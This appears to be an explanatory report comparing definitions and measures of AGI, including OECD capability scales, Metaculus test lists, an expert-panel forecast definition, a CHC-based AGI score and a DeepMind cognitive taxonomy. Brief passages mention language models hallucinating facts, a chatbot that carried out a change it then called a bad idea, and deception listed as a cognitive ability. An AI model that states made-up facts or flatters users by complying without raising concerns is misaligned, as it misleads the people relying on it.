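| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's AIBO robot |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic programs for planning and checking |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Large language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models and similar systems |
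| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in controlled factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

All the ratings are 2 or 3 partly because the experts who built the scales put the steps that AI had already achieved near the bottom and the remaining ones near the top. A rating of 3 therefore doesn't mean that AI is three-fifths of the way to human ability.

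According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the technical chapters and another 25 reviewed them. The experts used formal tests where they existed, along with competitions and studies of individual systems, and filled the gaps with their own judgement. The gaps were large for social interaction and creativity, which lack formal assessments.

The rule for assigning a level isn't consistent. The overview requires a system to have "most aspects" of a level, reliably, while the chapter on method says that AI at a given level can simulate *all* aspects up to that level. For language, the experts thought language models were on the border between Levels 2 and 3, because they reasoned poorly, made up facts and couldn't keep learning during use. They chose Level 3 because the models met most of its other requirements. If all aspects were required, the same evidence would put the models at Level 2. For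 problem solving, the experts decided that made-up facts left language models too brittle for Level 3, even though the models met some of its requirements.

The OECD's nine ratings draw on different AI systems. The creativity rating of 3 is based on AlphaZero, while language models typically reached only 2. The OECD suggests Level 5 on every scale as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence, but nine specialised systems could meet that benchmark between them. An AGI test would have to require a single system to reach Level 5 on all nine scales.

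Level 5 may also be too demanding. In the OECD's full descriptions, a system at this level can learn any language on the fly from small datasets and has unlimited social memory. No person has either ability, so a machine that matched people perfectly could still fall short of Level 5. The OECD acknowledges the related problem that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

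The OECD planned its first update for early 2026. Its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, features a new application of the scales but no new ratings. The working paper *The OECD AI exposure measure* describes this application, which compares AI's capabilities with what each occupation requires. The gap is smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for jobs that need contextual judgement and responsibility. According to the paper, the actual effects will depend on adoption, regulation, organisational change and social choice. The OECD therefore separates what AI can do from the effects of its use, while a profit threshold combines them.

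### Would two assessors agree?

Two groups of assessors rating the same system independently would agree most easily on profits already earned, since both could read the same audited accounts. They might disagree about whether the system could earn $100 billion in the future. Even perfect agreement about profits wouldn't make them a valid measure of general intelligence.

One group might apply OpenAI's charter by counting hours of work and the other by counting wages. Both would probably recognise a chatbot under the five stages, but they could easily disagree about whether a system that suggested a useful experiment had aided in invention. The research intern is a more specific standard, though they would still need OpenAI's internal records and a common pass mark to apply it.

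The OECD's assessors would have the best chance of agreeing on an actual judgement of ability, because they would start from written descriptions of each level and a shared body of evidence. They could still disagree about borderline cases like the language rating, and the OECD concedes that many researchers may not accept its ratings. It could measure disagreement between assessors by giving two panels the same evidence and comparing the levels they assign. Formal tests would reduce this disagreement, but they are scarcest for the upper levels, where a claim of AGI would be decided. The OECD planned to start developing tests in 2027 for the levels that lack them.

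## Fixed test lists in forecasting questions

Forecasters need a definition of AGI that lets everyone agree on whether it has arrived, because otherwise nobody can score their predictions. Metaculus, a website where users earn points for accurate predictions, has two questions that define AGI by a list of tests with pass marks.

A user named Anthony opened the first question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, in January 2020. Its four criteria are meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person. The second question, about the "first general AI system", has four harder criteria that at least some people could meet.

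| Question | Criterion | Pass mark | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Passes reliably | Only in shorter, easier tests |
| Weakly general | Winograd questions, which test common sense | 90% | Yes |
| Weakly general | Full SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages | 75th percentile of that year's students (a score of 600 in 2016) | Almost certainly |
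| Weakly general | The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, from the screen image and with standard controls | All 24 rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play | No known demonstration |
| First general | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | One pass | No known demonstration |
| First general | Robotic assembly of a detailed model car from written instructions | One satisfactory assembly | No known demonstration |
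| First general | MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 75% in every subject and 90% on average | Average yes, every subject unclear |
| First general | Interview-level programming problems from the APPS benchmark | 90% on the first attempt | Unclear |

A single "unified" system has to meet all four criteria on a list. In an early version of the first question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, such a system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress and identify objects while playing the video game. In the second question, model assembly replaces the video game. Matuschak reproduces the clause about a unified system from both questions in his public notes.

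The clause stops a developer from bundling a chatbot with a separate game-playing program, but it doesn't guarantee much generality. A developer could take one language model and train it further on SAT problems, Winograd questions and *Montezuma's Revenge*. This single system could describe what it was doing but might be no better at anything else. The early version made this slightly harder by allowing fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, but Metaculus later dropped that limit.

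### What remains on the first list

The SAT criterion is the easiest to settle. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section, around the 89th percentile. Current models can also read the questions from images of the pages.

Winograd questions ask what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it mean the suitcase. The designers hoped that a program couldn't answer correctly just by using statistics from large collections of text. But statistical methods did far better than anyone had anticipated, according to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*. In 2023 Google reported just over 90% for its PaLM 2 model on WinoGrande, a larger and harder version that the criterion names. So AI has met this criterion, but the result is weaker evidence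 of common sense than the designers hoped.

It is harder to say whether any system has met the Turing test criterion, because it refers to the Loebner Prize, a contest that has ended. Judges in the contest held conversations with programs and people. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* explains that to win the silver prize, a program had to convince judges that the human was the AI. No program had won that prize by the last contest, in 2019.

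The best substitute is an experiment by Jones and Bergen (2025), *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a language model, then guessed which was the person. When the researchers had told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the person 73% of the time. But Metaculus administrators interpret the criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, and the judges in this experiment were ordinary participants with little time. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that this would be the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one. A good judge can keep probing a system's weakness, whereas the questions on an SAT paper are fixed.

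*The Threshold of Weak AGI* (Smith, 2026) reports a more generous count from early 2026 by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. He considered three criteria met, including the Turing test, leaving only the Atari game unmet.

*Montezuma's Revenge* was a sensible choice in 2020. The player explores an underground temple full of traps and can go a long time without scoring, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little feedback. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, trained a program that sometimes found all 24 rooms but needed about two billion frames of play. At 60 frames a second, that is over 9,000 hours, more than 90 times the question's limit.

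Newer models learn unfamiliar games much faster. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. Tom's Hardware reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* that the model also finished the puzzle game *Portal* in that time, although the game was paused while the model was thinking.

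So the Atari criterion probably remains open more for lack of testing than because it is hard. Developers have little reason to publish results on a game from the 1980s. Still, neither result proves that Astra would pass, because *Montezuma's Revenge* requires well-timed jumps as well as planning. The rules are also ambiguous. They limit the hours of play but not the thinking time, so a tester could perhaps pause the game between moves. They also don't exclude a model that has read walkthroughs, though the requirement to "learn" the game suggests that the model should start as a beginner.

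One well-documented run could settle most of this. The early version accepts a direct demonstration or a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. Even this list relies on judges in borderline cases, because if people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

### What remains on the second list

OpenAI's o1 model exceeded 90% on average on MMLU in 2024. The requirement of 75% in *every* subject is harder to meet, partly because the test contains errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed. A system that knew virology perfectly could lose marks for disagreeing with a wrong answer key.

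The programming criterion uses the APPS problems, but developers now mostly report results on newer coding tests. A current model may therefore be able to solve 90% of the APPS problems without anyone having published the score.

The two-hour Turing test would be expensive to organise, and the five-minute experiment is poor evidence about it because a judge with two hours can return to an earlier answer, send a photograph or ask for a long piece of reasoning. Developers also usually train their chatbots to say that they are AI, so someone would have to prepare a model to claim to be human. This criterion may be both hard and untested. Robotic assembly, the only physical task on either list, looks like the criterion that is most clearly still hard for AI.

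### A definition that relies on a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, uses a definition with no test list. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

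The word "every" makes this very demanding. If there were 500 such occupations, a system that met the standard in 499 of them still wouldn't be AGI. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as workers improve with the help of AI.

FRI asked its panelists how likely it was that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year they would expect this if it happened. A footnote in the same publication describes AGI differently, as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top human performance is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks needn't include every occupation, which makes this version easier to meet in that respect.

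### Why the forecasts are so far apart

In this table, the middle half runs from the date by which forecasters give a 25% chance to the date by which they give a 75% chance.

| Definition | Forecast made | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 |
| Weakly general AI | October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – |
| Weakly general AI | Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
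| First general AI | October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| First general AI | Second half of 2026 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| FRI's AGI, experts | April–May 2026 | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 |
| FRI's AGI, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047 | – |

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

In the latest Metaculus figures, the medians for the two questions are a little over three years apart. Most of this gap probably comes from the different definitions, since the questions are on the same site and attract similar numbers of forecasters. In October 2025 the gap was more than five and a half years. It has narrowed mainly because forecasters now expect AI to pass the harder list of tests sooner, while their date for the easier list has barely changed.

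The gap of nearly 20 years between the second Metaculus question and FRI's experts is harder to explain, because both the definition and the forecasters differ. It is also larger than it looks. FRI's median year assumes that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, to which the median expert gives only an 80% chance. For a forecaster with exactly these views, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches

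$$\frac{0.50}{0.80} = 0.625$$

This is halfway between 50%, which the experts reach in 2050, and 75%, which they reach in 2065, so a straight line between them gives about 2057. That date is approximate because medians from different questions may not describe any one person's view.

FRI's definition must explain much of the gap. A system could pass all four tests on the second Metaculus list and still be a poor tax lawyer, or cost far too much to run. The same experts also expect rapid progress on narrower work. Their median forecast is that by 2030 AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. They seem to think AI will by then still be far from outperforming strong professionals in every office job.

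But people with similar definitions also disagree. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs, and gives a 50% chance of it by 2034. This standard is easier than FRI's because it allows failure in a tenth of jobs and has no cost limit. The definition is still much closer to FRI's than to a test list that includes an Atari game, but the forecast is within four years of the second Metaculus median and 16 years earlier than that of FRI's experts.

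The experts may also be underestimating AI progress. They predicted that by the end of 2026 the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% success would take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR added a model to its results that had already reached 3.1 hours.

No single figure therefore shows how many of the 20 years come from the definitions. Finding out would require asking the same people both questions. If their answers to the two questions were 15 years apart, the definitions would explain most of the gap. A difference of only three years would suggest that Metaculus users and FRI's experts mainly disagree about how fast AI is improving.

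### Fixed lists or expert judgement

A fixed list of tests is easy to check, and forecasters can see in advance what would prove them wrong, but the tests go out of date. Within a few years of the first Metaculus question, the contest it used had ended, statistical methods had passed its common-sense test, and developers had lost interest in its game. This would have been hard to foresee in 2020. Replacing the tests now would keep the question relevant, but forecasts made before and after the change would be about different events.

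FRI's definition should last longer, because a panel in 2045 can consider whatever AI systems and evidence exist by then. But its answer depends on the panel. The members include AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, and few of them would know whether a system outperforms the best actuaries or patent lawyers. By 2045 nobody will be able to test the professionals of 2025, so the panelists will have to estimate how good those professionals were.

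A forecaster who answers FRI's question also has to predict what other people will think. If she expects AGI in 2040 but thinks most of the panel will take five years to accept it, she should answer 2045. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* raises a related problem with another question, which asked the same panel what percentage of panelists in 2030 would say that progress had been "rapid". FRI had treated the answers as the probability of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that 60% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 60%, whatever she herself thinks. FRI corrected the wording of its report but maintained that its main findings still held. It had chosen the format so that it could eventually score the questions.

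A list is probably the better choice for an event expected within a few years, since its tests are less likely to become obsolete before the event happens. A panel is easier to defend for an event expected around 2050, because almost any list written today would be out of date by then. The second Metaculus question combines the two methods. It can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of its author and two experts. The vote lets the question resolve even if nobody builds the model car.

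## The AGI score based on human ability tests

Each Metaculus question has four tests. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues published a much longer list, drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. They define an AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth, so the definition has the same two dimensions as Google DeepMind's matrix. But their tests produce a single score from 0% to 100%, and only a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

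The 33 co-authors include the CHC researcher McGrew and Gary Marcus, although the list of tasks leaves out physical ones like the cooking test Marcus has proposed.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure human-level ability rather than economic value, since even a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions. They also don't present their score as a direct predictor of how much work AI will automate.

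### Ten abilities worth 10% each

The score is the sum of the points for ten broad abilities. Each ability is worth up to 10 points and divides into narrower abilities worth a few points each. The last two columns show the points that Hendrycks and colleagues gave to GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | Parts and their points | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
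| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading comprehension 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, images and video 4, combinations of these 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaningful material 3, exact recall 3 | 0 | 0 |
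| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generating images and video 3, visual reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech sounds 1, speech recognition 4, voice 3, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten simple tasks, such as reading, copying and reacting, 1 each | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

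Three of the abilities involve memory. Working memory holds information while the system is using it, for example to put a short list of words in alphabetical order. Long-term storage means keeping new information, such as the name of a person the system met two days ago. Retrieval means recalling stored knowledge quickly and without hallucinating (stating made-up information as fact).

Most of the list corresponds closely to CHC theory. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is called fluid reasoning in CHC. But Hendrycks and colleagues also include some parts for which they name no CHC counterpart, such as planning, natural-sounding speech and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe).

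In people, fluid reasoning strongly predicts performance on other cognitive tests, which might justify giving it extra weight. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this may not hold for AI systems. They weight all ten abilities equally because they don't know which matter most in a machine and want to reward breadth.

### How a task earns points

Science is worth 2 points and has three subjects: physics, chemistry and biology. The tests are Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take in college-level subjects. The top mark is 5. A system earns 1 point for a 5 in biology and another for a 5 in chemistry, while physics requires a 5 on two separate exams. If the system gets top marks in *n* subjects, then

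$$\text{science points} = \min(n, 2)$$

Knowing a third science subject earns no extra marks, so a system could get full marks for science without knowing any physics. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this because they are testing for a reasonable knowledge of science, not knowledge of every subject. They use the same rule for social science, which has five subjects, and history, which has four. The grader also has to check, for instance by rewording the questions, that the system hasn't just memorised the answers.

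To get the 2 points for common sense, a system must score more than 85% on PIQA, an AI benchmark of questions about everyday physical situations, and more than 80% on the commonsense part of ETHICS, an AI benchmark of moral judgements. There is no partial credit, so a system with 95% on PIQA and 79% on ETHICS gets neither point.

Other parts have different rules. To earn the 2 points for visual reasoning, a system must exceed 80% on each of five benchmarks. One of these tests whether it can read the hands of a clock, so a system that falls short only on clocks gets no points. Perception also has five tasks, but a system earns 2 points for doing one of them and 4 for doing all five, with nothing added for a second, third or fourth. Two systems with very similar abilities can therefore get different scores.

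Most of the score is criterion-referenced, meaning that it measures a system against fixed standards, even though the definition refers to a well-educated adult. A grader compares the system directly with people for only 20 of the 100 points. Ten of these are for speed, and a system earns each one by being at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. Another six are for fluency, which is tested with tasks such as listing as many uses for a pencil as possible in one minute.

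The other 4 are for induction, and they depend on percentiles. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of puzzles in which the test-taker finds the rule behind a pattern of shapes. Hendrycks and colleagues have two private sets of these puzzles, and they average the system's percentiles on the two sets. They do this once with the puzzles as images and once with the puzzles described in words. Each average percentile *p* earns

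$$f(p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p < 50 \\ 1 & \text{if } 50 \le p < 90 \\ 2 & \text{if } p \ge 90 \end{cases}$$

Suppose a system scores at the 96th and 88th percentiles on the two sets presented in words, and at the 40th and 50th on the two presented as images. Its average percentiles are 92 and 45, so it earns 2 points for the words and none for the images.

For another 8 points, Hendrycks and colleagues set the pass mark at the level humans reach. In deduction, for example, the mark is 86% on a set of logic questions, and in speech recognition, a system must get fewer than 5.83% of the words wrong in clear recordings. For the remaining 72 points, the standard is a fixed benchmark score, an exam mark or the grader's judgement of whether the system can do the task.

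Hendrycks and colleagues don't report giving anyone the whole battery, so it's unclear what a well-educated adult would score, though it would surely be less than 100%. A perfect score requires competition-level geometry, some multivariable calculus and the ability to recall at least 90% of a list of 10 to 20 words two days later. It also requires generating short videos, which people can't do without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not someone who merely has a college degree. The pass mark for AGI is therefore higher than the definition suggests.

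### Where the two models gained and lost points

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. It gained 7 points in reasoning, 6 each in mathematics and auditory processing, 4 each in visual processing and in reading and writing, and 3 in working memory and general knowledge combined. A third of the gain was in visual and auditory processing, and the version of GPT-4 tested had neither. So part of the improvement came from new kinds of input and output rather than better thinking.

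A model without sight loses points on several of the ten abilities. GPT-4 also scored zero on visual working memory, and it couldn't have attempted the induction puzzles as images. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that the abilities depend on each other and that many of their tasks combine them. Understanding a film, for example, requires sight, hearing and working memory.

GPT-5's reasoning score may have been lowered in the same way. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that models did worse than most people on Raven's puzzles presented as images. When the same puzzles were described in words, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. GPT-5 earned 2 of the 4 points for induction, probably for the version in words. Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott conclude that the remaining problem is likely perception, not reasoning.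 If they are right, a visual weakness lowered GPT-5's scores for both reasoning and visual processing.

Khoja and Hiscott also give results that show how far GPT-5 was from some of the pass marks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Pass mark | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE | Spatial reasoning | Above 80% | GPT-5: 70.8% on part of the test |
| MindCube | Spatial navigation | Above 90% on a small version | GPT-5: 59.7% |
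| SimpleQA | Hallucination on factual questions | Below 5% | GPT-5: above 30% |
| IntPhys 2 | Spotting physically implausible videos | Above 85% | Best models: slightly better than guessing |

People averaged 88.9% on the part of SPACE that GPT-5 took. If the rest of the test is about as hard for people, a system could pass at 81% and still score lower than the average person.

Superhuman performance earns no extra credit. GPT-5 reads, writes and does arithmetic much faster than people, but each of these earns only 1 point for speed. It got none of the other 7 speed points, because it was slow with images and sound. Thinking time counts too, and GPT-5 sometimes reasoned at length about tasks that should take a moment. Because each of the ten scores is capped, a model can't make up for a missing ability by being extraordinarily good at another, though it can still get a fairly high total without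 that ability.

### The zero for long-term memory storage

Long-term memory storage is the only ability on which both models scored zero. To test it, the grader shows the system new material, gives it 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, and then asks about the material in a new session. The material might be the hobbies of several invented people, the plot of a 3,000-word story or a short mathematical proof. In another task, a user tells the system to always use the Oxford comma, and a week later the grader checks whether it still does without a reminder. External tools such as internet search must be off.

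GPT-4 and GPT-5 could use what a person told them within a conversation, but they couldn't carry it into the next one because their parameters stayed fixed after training. Developers work around this by giving models very long inputs or letting them search stored documents, but Hendrycks and colleagues think these methods compensate for the missing ability rather than provide it.

Khoja and Hiscott think ordinary research and engineering can close the other gaps in GPT-5's profile, but they expect memory storage to need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model with a score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the same article, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. The forecast depends heavily on memory, since a system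 with no long-term storage can't score above 90%.

### Grading by hand

Most AI benchmarks are datasets with an answer key, so a computer can score a system's answers. Hendrycks and colleagues instead describe tasks and give example questions, sometimes with a benchmark. Anyone can then test a system and grade it by hand.

They prefer task descriptions to specific datasets because a dataset rarely covers the whole ability it is supposed to measure. Companies may also train their models on questions very similar to those in a well-known dataset, which raises the score without improving the ability much. A task description should also stay useful for longer, because graders can use the best tests available at the time.

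The Metaculus list makes a score of 90% on Winograd questions, which are puzzles about pronouns, a criterion in itself. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want to know whether a system understands sentences, and they treat a score above 85% on the WinoGrande version as strong evidence that it does. If the questions leaked into training data, a grader could write new ones without changing their definition.

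Hendrycks and colleagues say that reaching a benchmark score is usually necessary to get the points but not sufficient. For arithmetic, however, scoring more than 95% on a set of word problems is sufficient, provided the system hasn't memorised them. For theory of mind, human-level scores on two benchmarks are necessary but not sufficient, so the grader still has to decide what else to check.

This flexibility makes the score harder to repeat. By a rough count, graders have only example questions to guide them for about a third of the points. They have to decide for themselves when a synthetic voice sounds natural, or how many typos a system may miss in a long document. The memory tasks call for "48 hours' worth of experiences", but a model can read in minutes what would take a person two days, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify what the experiences should be. Their Raven's puzzles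 are private, so developers can't train on them, but outsiders can't repeat the test exactly either.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to give different scores, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. They don't report how often separate graders agreed. If one grader withheld 15 of the points that depend on judgement and another awarded them, their totals for the same model would differ by half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

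The published score for GPT-5 has changed slightly, even though the model hasn't. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) quotes the 58% from the first version of the paper, and a later revision gives 57%.

### Scores for newer models

On 19 August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In late 2025 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* announced a public dashboard that tracks the industry's progress towards AGI under this definition, but the announcement gives no score. No outside group seems to have published a full regrading of either model. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) use the framework for another purpose in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, reducing its ten abilities to two for a mathematical model of how using AI might affect people's thinking.

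The 57% score is for a 2025 model, so it probably understates what the best systems can do now. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, a one-point task in which a system has to discover an unstated sorting rule and notice when it changes. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this task to ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games on which GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on most levels, so Astra might well earn that point. Estimating the other 99 points from scattered benchmark results would be guesswork, especially for memory storage, which needs tests of its own.

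### Limits and objections

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are in English and that those on culture are mostly American. A system that knew Brazilian music and politics thoroughly could therefore still lose points for not recognising the start of "White Christmas". They also acknowledge that other lists of tasks and other weights would be reasonable.

The equal weights have drawn the most criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, considers the framework a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but objects that it treats intelligence as a flat checklist. A system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage earns 9 points for the pair, the same as a system with those scores swapped, even though being unable to retain anything new is a much greater handicap than being slow.

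Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated much of this. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the score. They could also reply that changing the weights can't change whether a system qualifies as AGI, because qualifying requires 100%.

But the weights do affect claims about progress, and here Reynolds has a good case. If memory storage were worth 30% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to

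$$\frac{57}{90} \times 70\% \approx 44\%$$

Even the direction of the change depends on the weights, since extra weight on mathematics would have raised the score. Khoja and Hiscott describe GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI", which is true only under the weights that Hendrycks and colleagues chose. The figure also doesn't measure the remaining effort, since Khoja and Hiscott expect the 10 points for memory to be harder to gain than the others. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* also objects to the simple average and proposes another way to combine the scores.

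Reynolds also criticises testing each system only once. A system might solve a problem today and fail a similar one tomorrow. The memory tasks run over a longer period, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't require graders to repeat the tests of the other abilities. They could add this requirement fairly easily, though it would make grading by hand even slower.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, is more favourable about the score's breadth. Psychologists worked out the structure of human abilities before the debate about AGI began, so a developer can't choose which abilities count after seeing its model's results. Later choices, such as how to adapt the tests and weight the scores, don't have this independent origin.

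According to the same paper, the definition doesn't make clear whether a system only has to perform well when someone prompts it. Almost all the example tasks begin with a request. The Oxford comma task is a partial exception, since the system has to remember the preference by itself, but someone still asks it to write. A system that never took initiative could apparently score 100%, but it would not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to be "highly autonomous".

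A post on the forum LessWrong, *a bad definition of agi*, argues that the tests miss something most people have and language models lack, though it admits that nobody has yet defined what this is. It describes a chatbot that made a change on request and, when asked whether the change was a good idea, replied that it absolutely wasn't. The post compares this to a hairdresser who gives a customer exactly the haircut she asked for and then tells her it looks awful.

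Nobody can test for the missing quality directly without a definition of it, but the haircut example suggests a good task, which is to give the system a bad instruction and see whether it objects before carrying it out. None of the example tasks from Hendrycks and colleagues does this. Khoja and Hiscott claim only that their definition is precise enough for people to compare their forecasts, not that it captures what everyone means by AGI. A critic who thinks it leaves something out can at least say which task to add.

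## Google DeepMind's cognitive taxonomy and testing protocol

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different list of abilities and a stricter way to compare AI systems with people. They argue that earlier measures, including the score from Hendrycks and colleagues, cover too little of human cognition and lack robust human comparisons. The second criticism is fair, since only 20 of that score's 100 points depend on a direct comparison with people.

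The new framework has no pass mark for AGI. Burnell and colleagues think a system that performs worse than people in any of ten "cognitive faculties" clearly lacks the generality of human intelligence, but they don't claim that a system that matches people in all ten is an AGI.

### The ten faculties

Eight of the faculties are basic, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that use several of the eight. The paper describes narrower abilities within each faculty but supplies no tests for them, so the last column below gives simple examples of possible tests.

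| Faculty | What it covers | One narrower ability | A possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text | Visual counting | Count the birds in a photograph |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | Computer control | Move files exactly as instructed, using a mouse and keyboard |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring distractions | Follow one speaker while two others talk |
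| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills | Language learning | Study an invented language, then translate new sentences |
| Memory | Keeping information over time | Remembering to act later | Give a reminder about milk when the user mentions shopping |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Deduction | Decide whether a conclusion must follow from three statements |
| Metacognition | Knowing and monitoring one's own thinking | Confidence calibration | Give the chance that each answer is right, then compare with the results |
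| Executive functions | Directing thought and action towards a goal | Inhibitory control | Name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions in a particular domain | Causal problem solving | Work out which of several switches is faulty |
| Social cognition (composite) | Understanding social situations and responding well | Theory of mind | Predict where someone will look for keys that were moved while she was out |

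CHC theory comes mainly from statistical analysis of test scores, while the taxonomy also draws on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. Some people with brain damage, for example, can see simple features of an object but can't recognise it, which is a reason to list those two abilities separately. Burnell and colleagues call the taxonomy a starting point, and they only hypothesise that its ten faculties capture what a general system needs.

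Some of the boundaries are hard to test, such as the one between learning and memory. If a system reads a new fact on Monday and can't recall it on Tuesday, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it well enough to answer a question on Monday and then forgotten it. A tester who asks only on Tuesday can't tell which happened.

The taxonomy is supposed to describe what a system can do, not how it does it, but it doesn't do this consistently. It normally excludes automatic pattern matching from reasoning, though a system that matched patterns well enough could give the same answers as one that reasoned. It also lists generating internal thoughts as an ability, with the caveat that such thoughts may be impossible to evaluate.

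### Differences from the CHC-based score

Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as one of the ten abilities in their score, and GPT-5 lost seven points on it. Burnell and colleagues don't treat speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Two systems could therefore have identical profiles but very different speeds. Burnell and colleagues want testers to record speed separately for every kind of task, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

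The taxonomy has separate categories for metacognition, attention and social cognition. The older score has no separate category for metacognition or attention, and it gives theory of mind two points within reasoning. Social cognition in the taxonomy also includes cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception. The paper notes that persuasion and deception could be harmful, but an assessment covering the full list would still credit a system for being good at them.

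The CHC-based score treats general knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing as three of its ten abilities, and they accounted for 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. DeepMind's taxonomy instead places these subjects within other abilities, with knowledge under memory, reading under perception, writing under generation, and mathematics under reasoning and problem solving. A model that is strong mainly in these subjects would probably have a less impressive profile under the taxonomy.

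But the broader memory category could hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 nine points for general knowledge and none for storing new memories. A tester who averaged the two into one memory score might report that the model's memory was moderately good. Tests of the separate learning faculty should reveal part of the weakness, and testers could show the rest by also publishing results for the narrower abilities.

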